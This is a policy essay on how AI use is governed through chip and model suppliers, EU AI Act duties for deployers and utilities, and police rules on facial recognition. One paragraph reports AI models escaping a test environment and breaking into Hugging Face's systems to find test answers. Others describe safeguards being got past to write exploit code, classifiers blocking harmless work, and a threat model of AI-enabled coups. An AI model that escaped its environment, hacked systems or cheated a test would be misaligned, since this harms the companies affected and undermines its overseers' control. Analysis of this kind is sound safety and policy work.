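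Under the November rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also applies if a data centre's owner starts serving such customers years after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

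The threshold suits the rule's purpose of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips abroad, but it does much less to control how anyone uses a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 can hold the three terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer could run more than a dozen copies without reaching the threshold. The customer could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, because the rule adds up computing power only within a single data centre or linked group.

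### Model access

A company that rents out its own model can see what customers ask and what the model answers, so it can set much more specific conditions than a cloud company. Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, combine screening with data retention. Classifiers check each request for signs of a cyberattack and send blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse that a single request would not reveal, so that it can shut down any attacks it finds. Some customers object to the data retention, and the screening blocks a good deal of legitimate work because Anthropic deliberately set it to stop even requests that are probably harmless.

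When another company resells a model, the developer must rely on that company to check customers and enforce the developer's terms. For example, Cen and colleagues cite a report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud. Large customers may also refuse a developer's terms, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic sought limits on military use.

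### Sites that host downloadable models

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. A host knows which account uploaded a model and how often people download it, but not what they do with it afterwards. It can set rules for uploads, require people to identify themselves before downloading, and remove models that break the rules. Removal stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can still use them or upload them elsewhere.

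A host therefore has the most influence before it makes a model public. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes that developers release more capable models only after showing that they can do so safely. Hosts could help by refusing models that have not passed agreed tests. This would be a weakest-link arrangement, since a developer refused by one host could use another or publish the files on its own site. Refusals would still slow the spread of models from small developers that depend on a well-known host to find users.

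Hosts also need good security, because an intruder who altered a popular model's files could harm everyone who downloaded them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself.

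### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a model supplier to cut off users around the world. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

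According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had used the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that all of them could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but if it is correct, the suspension did little to stop attackers from doing what the Amazon researchers had done.

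The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

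Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account, because many companies had built the models into their own software. It took effect within hours and needed no customer's consent, but it forced Anthropic to cut off Americans the government did not want to exclude. With reliable checks on customers, Anthropic could have obeyed the order and kept serving those Americans, but it would have had to record the nationality of an enormous number of people.

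### Where suppliers lose control

An organisation that owns its chips and has downloaded a model needs neither a cloud company nor a model supplier. The law may still bind it, but no supplier can see what it is doing or switch off its copy. Some downloaded copies no longer have working safeguards, and the developer cannot restore those safeguards. In the United States, the November rule also removed an export-control category for model weights, which the previous administration had created in January 2025 and the government had never enforced.

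Customers can also turn to foreign suppliers. A company that loses access to Claude can rent a model from Moonshot, whose best model was about two months behind Anthropic's when Moonshot published its weights. The US government cannot order Moonshot to drop a customer, but it may have some influence through the supply of chips. Cen and colleagues cite a report that ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sales. That influence will shrink if China learns to make enough good chips of its own.

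Suppliers therefore have the most control over the training of new frontier models, which takes thousands of chips, and over the newest models, which only their developers can provide. They have the least control over the capabilities of models that anyone can download.

### The danger of concentrated power

Critics object that controlling AI through suppliers gives too much power to a few companies and the governments that can command them. After the June suspension, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology Europeans relied on. Bove (2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A government could use the same power to win a trade dispute or punish a critic. Companies could also abuse their position. Cen and colleagues warn that firms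 at the top of the supply chain can set prices, and cite concerns that AI companies may gain too much influence over their regulators.

Such abuses could make the controls less effective. Each time a government cuts off foreign users, it gives them a reason to switch to downloadable models or to suppliers in other countries. Even a threat that works may therefore leave the government with fewer users it can cut off later.

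Supporters can reply that these companies and governments already have this power, and that clear rules would restrain it. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but argues that the process should be transparent, fair and set out in law. It also wants the same rules for all frontier developers, which would protect it from being singled out. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has begun drafting a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. One factor in the proposed scale is whether existing tools, including weaker models, can already do what the failure makes possible. Under such a test, the government would have found the June order harder to justify.

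Even a fair American law would leave foreign customers with little say. People in Lyon cannot vote in US elections, and a hospital there might have no right to go to an American court to challenge an order cutting off its service. To protect the hospital, France or the EU would need an agreement with the United States on when the US government may order a supplier to cut off foreign users, how much notice those users must receive and who can hear an appeal.

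## Companies and infrastructure operators that use AI

A company that runs its own copy of a model has no supplier that can see what it does or cut off its access, so the law has to impose duties on the company itself. Companies that rent models need such duties too, because a supplier can read a customer's request but may not know what the customer will do with the answer. These duties are hard to write because neither the developer, who knows the model, nor the deployer, who knows how it is used, sees the whole system.

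### What each company knows

Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine as an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude lost money in its first month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. With newer models and better oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Although Anthropic knew far more about Claude than the newspaper did, the results in its own offices were a poor guide to how the system would perform at the newspaper's.

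Many systems involve more companies than that. One trains the model, another adapts it for a particular trade and a third uses it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the company using the system may not learn of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, the supplier may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when the parts work together. Suppose a model misreads one fault report in a thousand, and the scheduling software connected to it acts on every report without a person checking it. Each part might pass its own maker's tests, but together they will sometimes send a repair crew to the wrong place.

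Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, want regulators to divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented. The company using the AI would still bear most of the responsibility.

### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Most of these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education and critical infrastructure. People who use AI only for personal purposes have no deployer duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

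Providers have more obligations. Under Article 16, they must run a quality management system and keep technical documentation. They must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it, and they must correct faults that appear later. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16 and the other articles discussed here.

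Article 26 sets the duties of deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty through the financial rules they already follow, and police have rules of their own.

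The deployer monitors the system using the provider's instructions, so those instructions need to cover what might go wrong. A deployer could follow them faithfully and still miss a danger specific to its own workplace.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act turns a deployer into a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on all of a provider's duties under Article 16. The chatbot's supplier stops being the provider of that particular system, but must give the employer documentation, warn it of known failures and let it test the system. The supplier owes none of this help if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer must assess the system with no right to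 the supplier's help, even though the supplier knows the system's weaknesses better.

The European Commission has proposed a limit on such exclusions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a supplier that advertises its chatbot to recruiters could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding recruitment in its terms. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

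Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. If the insurer in Lyon used a model to price health cover, it would have to describe in its assessment how and how often it would use the model, who might be harmed and how, who would oversee the model, and what it would do if harm occurred. It would then send the results to the national authority. Article 27 exempts safety systems in critical infrastructure, even if a public body runs them.

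These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, are 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would assess systems. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, more than two years before the duties for most high-risk uses will begin.

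### Guidance for critical infrastructure

In electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is a *safety component*, a term the July amendment narrowed. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only improves efficiency or convenience.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that safety components are high-risk because their failure could endanger people's lives. Examples include systems that adjust traffic lights or sense pressure in a water main. A system that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance is not high-risk if the pipeline's existing safety systems still work independently. A system that warns a grid control centre of an approaching outage is not high-risk either, because an operator decides what to do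 and has other safeguards.

Some of the distinctions are very fine. The Commission classes software that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it looks for anomalies so that an operator can check them. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

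The reasoning holds as long as operators keep their other safeguards. If a maintenance tool works well for three years, a utility may cut back on manual inspections, and the tool then becomes essential even though nobody has changed its software. The draft partly allows for this. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists six safety functions from the draft, including detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if left unaddressed.

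According to McCann FitzGerald, a system qualifies under the infrastructure heading only if the government has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. Operators do not have to tell suppliers their status, and may instead ask for a compliant system in their purchasing documents. If an operator does neither, the supplier may not know that it is selling a high-risk system.

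### An electric utility's maintenance agents

Suppose a regional electric utility in the EU, which its government has designated as a critical entity, downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro. It fine-tunes the model on ten years of repair records and uses it to run maintenance agents. At first the agents read sensor data and suggest repairs. Later the utility lets them move power between lines to reduce wear on ageing equipment.

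**Downloading the model.** Moonshot published the weights, so it has the duties of a model provider, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, so this duty appears to cover Moonshot once the agents become high-risk. However, Moonshot does not know that the utility has its model, and the utility has no way under Article 25 to obtain an agreement if Moonshot ignores its request. The separate duty to help a new provider probably does not apply to Moonshot either, because it falls on companies that supplied an AI *system*, and Moonshot published only a model, without the interface and other parts that would make it a system.

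A utility that builds a system on a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. If the system is high-risk, the utility must document what it controls, which *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) identifies as the fine-tuning data and the documents the system looks up while working. For the original training, the utility can rely on Moonshot's summary of the training data, but that summary would not show how reliably Kimi reads a transformer's temperature log. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but errors in power grid maintenance are not among them.

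While the agents only make suggestions, they are probably not high-risk, because staff make the decisions and other safety systems remain in place. In that case, nobody has a duty under Article 16 or 26 to test them, monitor them or keep their logs. The utility is only required to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. This is the largest gap in the case, because Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI's suggestions may eventually approve them without thinking.

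Once a utility's AI agents can redirect power, whether they count as high-risk is open to dispute. The utility intends them to reduce wear, which could be seen as an efficiency purpose, but a malfunction could cut power to a hospital. If the agents are high-risk, the utility must carry out a conformity assessment, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agents and keep their logs. Because the utility is both provider and deployer, it writes the instructions it must follow, and no second company checks its judgement.

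A person cannot approve every action of an agent that acts within seconds. Paul and Nandy propose that people approve irreversible actions in advance, review moderately important ones afterwards and check a random sample of the rest. Suppose a utility's agents take 10,000 minor actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour days. Checking a random sample of 300 would take ten hours of work, and if 1% of the actions were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^300). The utility would learn of a recurring fault this way, but it would miss most of that day's 100 mistakes.

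**Updating the system.** The Act requires continuous risk management, but it requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". In a hypothetical example from Paul and Nandy, the owner of a financial chatbot updates its reference documents, and its rate of false answers rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody orders a new assessment because the model's weights have not changed. New repair manuals could likewise make the utility's agents less accurate without prompting a new assessment.

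After a serious incident, a deployer must inform the provider first and then the authorities. Here the utility is also the provider, so the first step notifies no one else. Article 26 does not require the utility to tell Moonshot or other utilities that run the same model, although they may share the flaw. Moonshot could announce a flaw publicly but could not contact everyone who had downloaded the weights.

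The utility could avoid most of these duties for a time by installing its agents early. McCann FitzGerald explains that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that is unsure whether it could comply therefore has a reason to install its agents before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them safer.

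### How the US and Singaporean frameworks differ

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. It divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Wang (2026) emphasises in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that each organisation adapts these functions to its own needs, resources and tolerance for risk. The utility would first decide who answers for the agents, then list what could go wrong on its own grid, test how often each problem occurs, and choose which risks to reduce.

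Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents in 2026. According to Wang, it makes organisations accountable for the agents they deploy and calls for meaningful human control over those agents throughout their use. Organisations are also meant to settle who is responsible for what, among their own staff and with outside companies.

Under either framework, the utility would start managing the risks while its agents were still only making suggestions. This is an advantage over the EU's approach, under which the utility would have to decide whether the agents were safety components. But a utility that ignored NIST's framework would break no law. Both frameworks also make the deployer responsible for managing the risks without giving it a right to information from Moonshot, so it would still lack the developer's knowledge.

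Settling responsibility with outside companies is especially hard when the companies' agents deal directly with each other. If the utility's agent orders a transformer from a manufacturer's agent, current technical protocols can show that each agent had permission to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that showing permission does not establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The paper proposes an official register that ties every agent to a person or company. It is promoting its own design, but the two companies would face the same problem if they used a contract instead.

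### Who should have the final say over an action

Wang argues that the organisation that authorises an AI system's action and bears its consequences should have final authority over it, because the developer lacks the knowledge the decision requires. For example, when an agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, the developer doesn't know whether the firm is an approved recipient, whether the account belongs to the firm or to one of its employees, or how sensitive the case is. Similarly, when an agent changes a payment system or gives a contractor access to restricted data, the developer sees the command but not what depends on it.

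Wang adds that the deployer must explain mistakes to customers and regulators, so if the developer made the decision, the deployer would have to answer for a decision it did not make. Wang also objects to giving a few developers more power while they are disclosing less about their models. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

The case for focusing on developers is that they see dangerous abilities first. A developer can test a model for months before any customer has it, and a customer may never discover that the model can help build a weapon. Deployers also vary widely in skill, and a safeguard built into a rented model protects everyone who uses it. Wang treats Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the main representative of this view. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued for testing and auditing frontier models, and for blocking or reversing releases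 that do not meet safety standards.

Wang concedes that developers often need strong authority over whether to release a frontier model, scale it up or give it access to dangerous tools, and that deployers should not overrule a developer's safety limits for convenience. That leaves little to dispute, since none of the policies that Wang attributes to Amodei would give Anthropic a say in whether a utility switches off a particular line.

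Wang works for Ond Holdings, a company in Toronto, and the paper favours Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a design in which every action carries a record of who approved it and what happened. Wang acknowledges that being closer to this design than to its rivals could bias the analysis. This may have affected the scoring. Wang puts the deployer ahead on five of six criteria, but two of those five are whether a control works across different suppliers' software and whether it leaves a complete record, and the favoured design aims to provide both. Wang also treats the NIST and Singaporean frameworks as evidence for giving authority to the deployer. These are guides for organisations that use AI, so their focus on those organisations' responsibilities does not show that developers should have less authority.

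Another weakness of Wang's argument is that the deployer may not bear the worst consequences. The utility would pay the legal and commercial costs of a blackout, but a patient whose ventilator stopped would suffer far more. If authority should belong to whoever bears the consequences, the utility has only a partial claim to it, and a public regulator should be able to set limits on patients' behalf. The argument works best for actions that mainly affect the deployer, such as a change to its own payroll software.

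The argument for the developer has a different limit, because a developer cannot enforce its decisions on a downloaded copy of its model. Once the utility has Kimi's weights, the utility has the final say, whether it is competent or not, and only the law can restrain it.

For rented models, the two kinds of authority can coexist because each is a power to refuse. Anthropic can refuse to let Claude write an attack on a power station, and the utility can refuse to let Claude operate its switches. An action goes ahead only if neither objects. The developer's safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a utility's test of its own defences, so the utility needs a way to ask the developer for an exception.

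### Whether deployers can meet their duties

Nobody yet knows how well companies will comply with Article 26, since it does not apply until December 2027. The EU's experience of preparing for it is discouraging, as lawmakers acknowledged in the July regulation that compliance has been a heavier burden than they expected. The original Act obliged every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff understood AI. The July regulation requires only measures to support that understanding, partly because the stricter duty was hardest on small companies. It also extends some concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

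Surveys suggest the same, though the companies that published them sell technology to the businesses they surveyed. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and a Cisco study that rated only about 13% of organisations as fully prepared for AI. Neither measured compliance with particular duties, such as keeping logs. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations already use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge, and a company cannot monitor systems it does not know it has. They give no figures for this unapproved use.

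Automation could reduce the work. Paul and Nandy turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 checks that software can run before and during use. They tested the checks on two companies' systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a lower-risk content generator. The checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, including three violations serious enough to bring penalties, and cut labour by about 75%. Two cases are too few to show that the checks work in general, and Paul and Nandy were testing their own tool. A company also needs engineers to connect the checks to its systems and must choose its own thresholds, because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number.

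Small companies are the least likely to have such engineers. Reed and colleagues note that the companies that adapt models for particular trades are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, although harm usually occurs in the settings they adapt the models for. The burden depends heavily on what a company decides to do itself. If a small utility buys a finished maintenance system that is high-risk, it must oversee and monitor the system and keep its logs, while the seller must document and assess it. If the utility fine-tunes a free model instead, it saves the purchase price but takes on the seller's duties too.

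## Police and other law enforcement agencies

Police forces deploy AI too, and unlike utilities, they can search a house or lock someone up because of its output. Police also enforce the law, so those who investigate the misuse of AI may hold it themselves and have an interest in loose rules. In many countries, no single organisation can speak for the police. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of which answer to a city, county or state, while England and Wales have 43 territorial forces.

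Most official evidence on whether police obey AI rules concerns facial recognition, a much older and narrower technology than a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *retrospective* use, software compares an image, such as a security camera frame, with stored photographs and lists the most similar faces. In *live* use, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that forces across the country search a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records, and that 13 of the 43 forces used live facial recognition as of March 2026.

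### Who can commit a police force

A police chief can withdraw a promise made by an earlier chief. Milwaukee's police department has banned facial recognition, but courts there are still handling cases in which officers used it before the ban (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*).

A city council can bind its police more firmly. New York's council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in 2020, which requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy on how it uses each surveillance technology. The council amended the law in 2025, and the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) records that the department revised its policy to comply. But a disclosure law does not give the council control over purchases. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, 2026) reports that the department acquired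 its systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

National governments often have less control over their police than their treaty partners might assume. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has paid for more live facial recognition vans, but each force decides whether its officers may scan faces with their phones. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that Merseyside Police had put such an app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order local police to run a federal programme. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but if an AI treaty required local police to keep logs for inspectors, the federal government might have to persuade states and cities to cooperate. Treaties can also give police more freedom than soldiers,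 as the chemical weapons treaty does with tear gas.

Courts can impose limits on a police force that has not agreed to any. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match, and his lawsuit ended in a 2024 settlement that forbids them to arrest anyone based on a match alone. But courts act only after someone brings a case, and the Detroit settlement does not apply to other forces.

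Suppliers can refuse to serve police. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in 2020, but they could still buy it from other companies. A supplier that also holds the data has more influence. Flock runs a nationwide American network of cameras that read number plates, and its settings affect which agencies can search the records. *Flock's nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* (Kimery, 2026) describes Senate testimony and cases of misuse that have raised doubts about how well this sharing is overseen.

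### The EU's limits on police

The EU's AI Act binds police in most of the EU. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the Act's bans on certain police uses of AI rest on the EU's powers over data protection rather than the single market. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs from parts of EU police law, so the bans bind Ireland only in part and do not bind Denmark.

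Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using live systems to identify people at a distance in public places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use them to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to counter an imminent threat to life or a threatened terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each exception applies only in member states that have passed their own law allowing it.

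Suppose France had passed such a law and police in Lyon wanted to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the police would first have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. They would then need permission from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The search could only confirm the identity of the people it targeted, and the police would have to weigh the harm to the child against the effect on everyone else in the station, as Prighter's copy of the article shows. The permission would also limit the time, the place and the people sought.

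In an emergency, the Lyon police could start scanning before getting a judge's permission, as long as they asked for it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35* restricts this to cases where getting permission beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refused, the police would have to stop at once and delete the results.

The Act is much more lenient about searches of recorded footage than about live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) discusses this distinction. Police who search recordings for a suspect will have up to 48 hours to ask for authorisation. They will not need authorisation to first identify a suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime, so a detective with a picture of a burglar could search a database without involving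 a judge. Police who may not scan a crowd live could film it and search the recording for a suspect the next day. Retrospective searches are the most common police use of the technology, so the strictest rules cover a small part of police use.

Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk police uses. They include assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime or become a victim, detecting lies, judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. Article 5 bans predictions of crime that rely only on a person's profile or personality.

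The Lyon police could also download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own servers. The system would probably not be high-risk if they used it to translate messages from a seized phone, but it would be if they asked it to rank the phone's contacts by how likely each was to have committed a crime. Officers could switch between these uses by typing a different request, and no supplier would see the change. Like other high-risk duties, those for police do not start until December 2027.

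Public bodies that use high-risk AI systems will have to register them in an EU database. Most of the database is open to everyone, but police entries contain less information and go into a section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. When a police force builds its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, where supervisors with security clearance can inspect them. This secrecy may stop gangs from learning which tools to avoid, but it also prevents defence lawyers from using the register to find out whether AI helped to identify a client.

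### American rules and the INTERPOL–UNICRI toolkit

American rules depend on which government runs the agency. White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes many law enforcement uses. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, the memorandum excludes national security systems, and it does not bind local police.

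State laws on police use of AI differ widely. Maryland's 2024 law restricts facial recognition to listed crimes and forbids arrests based only on a match. California's SB 524, passed in 2025, requires police reports written with AI to disclose its use. Departments must also keep the AI's first draft, so a lawyer can compare it with the version the officer signed. This rule suits a world of downloadable models because it applies to the report, whichever model wrote it.

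For countries with no such laws, the main international guidance is the *Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement*. INTERPOL, the police organisation with 196 member countries, and UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, published it in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It sets out five principles: lawfulness, minimising harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. A force can use one questionnaire to judge whether it is ready to adopt AI, and another to rate the likelihood and severity of a system's possible harms. Even a small force could use the toolkit without waiting for its parliament to pass a law. But the toolkit is voluntary and forces assess themselves, so a completed questionnaire is poor evidence to other countries that a force is using AI responsibly.

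### Whether police have kept the rules

South Wales Police is the best example of a force that came to follow the rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited the force some years after it lost in the Court of Appeal. The audit found that South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police were complying with data protection law, and gave a "high level of assurance" about their procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition cameras after 77 deployments because early findings from an evaluation raised concerns about accuracy and bias. It stopped before the ICO's auditors arrived, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

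California's attorney general interprets state law as barring local police from sharing number-plate records with federal agencies. In June 2026 an audit found that federal agencies had still searched the San Francisco police's records through Flock's system (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros 2026, *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*). A police force's promise does little if agencies that haven't made the same promise can use its systems.

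New York City's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act, a law on publishing police policies, but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping (The Chief, *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*). The NYPD ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025. Its own policy requires a supervisor to approve a match before detectives receive it, but about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches skipped that review. These figures come from *Biometrics* (2026), a summary of the findings by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

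Police and prosecutors can both fail to catch a false facial recognition match. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, for a crime committed by a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall. They held him for two days, and prosecutors continued the case after his lawyers offered evidence that he had been elsewhere. The Legal Aid Society, which defended him, knows of seven such wrongful arrests in five years. There may be more, because other victims may have had different lawyers or never learned that police had used the software. In a letter to the authorities, the Legal Aid Society (2025) also accused the department of evading its own limits on searching photographs from outside its collection. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful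 arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

In November 2026, British inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a retrospective match is only a lead, and that in a few cases officers had relied on one too heavily. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces found inconsistent compliance and a need for "significant improvements", with better results for live facial recognition than for retrospective use.

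One explanation is that a van with cameras on its roof attracts protesters and journalists, while a detective's desk search does not. The Essex audit is an exception, because the ICO rated that force higher for retrospective use. Still, if visibility does improve compliance, rules will be hardest to enforce for language models, because officers can use these without anyone outside the station noticing.

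Supervisors also depend on what police tell them. The ICO complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about bias in the algorithm that police forces across the UK used to search the national database, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

### Force without human cooperation

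A larger danger is that police, or the politicians who command them, could stop needing other people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. At present even dictators need soldiers, officials and police officers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. AI that replaced them could be loyal to a single leader. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system that many agencies use, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

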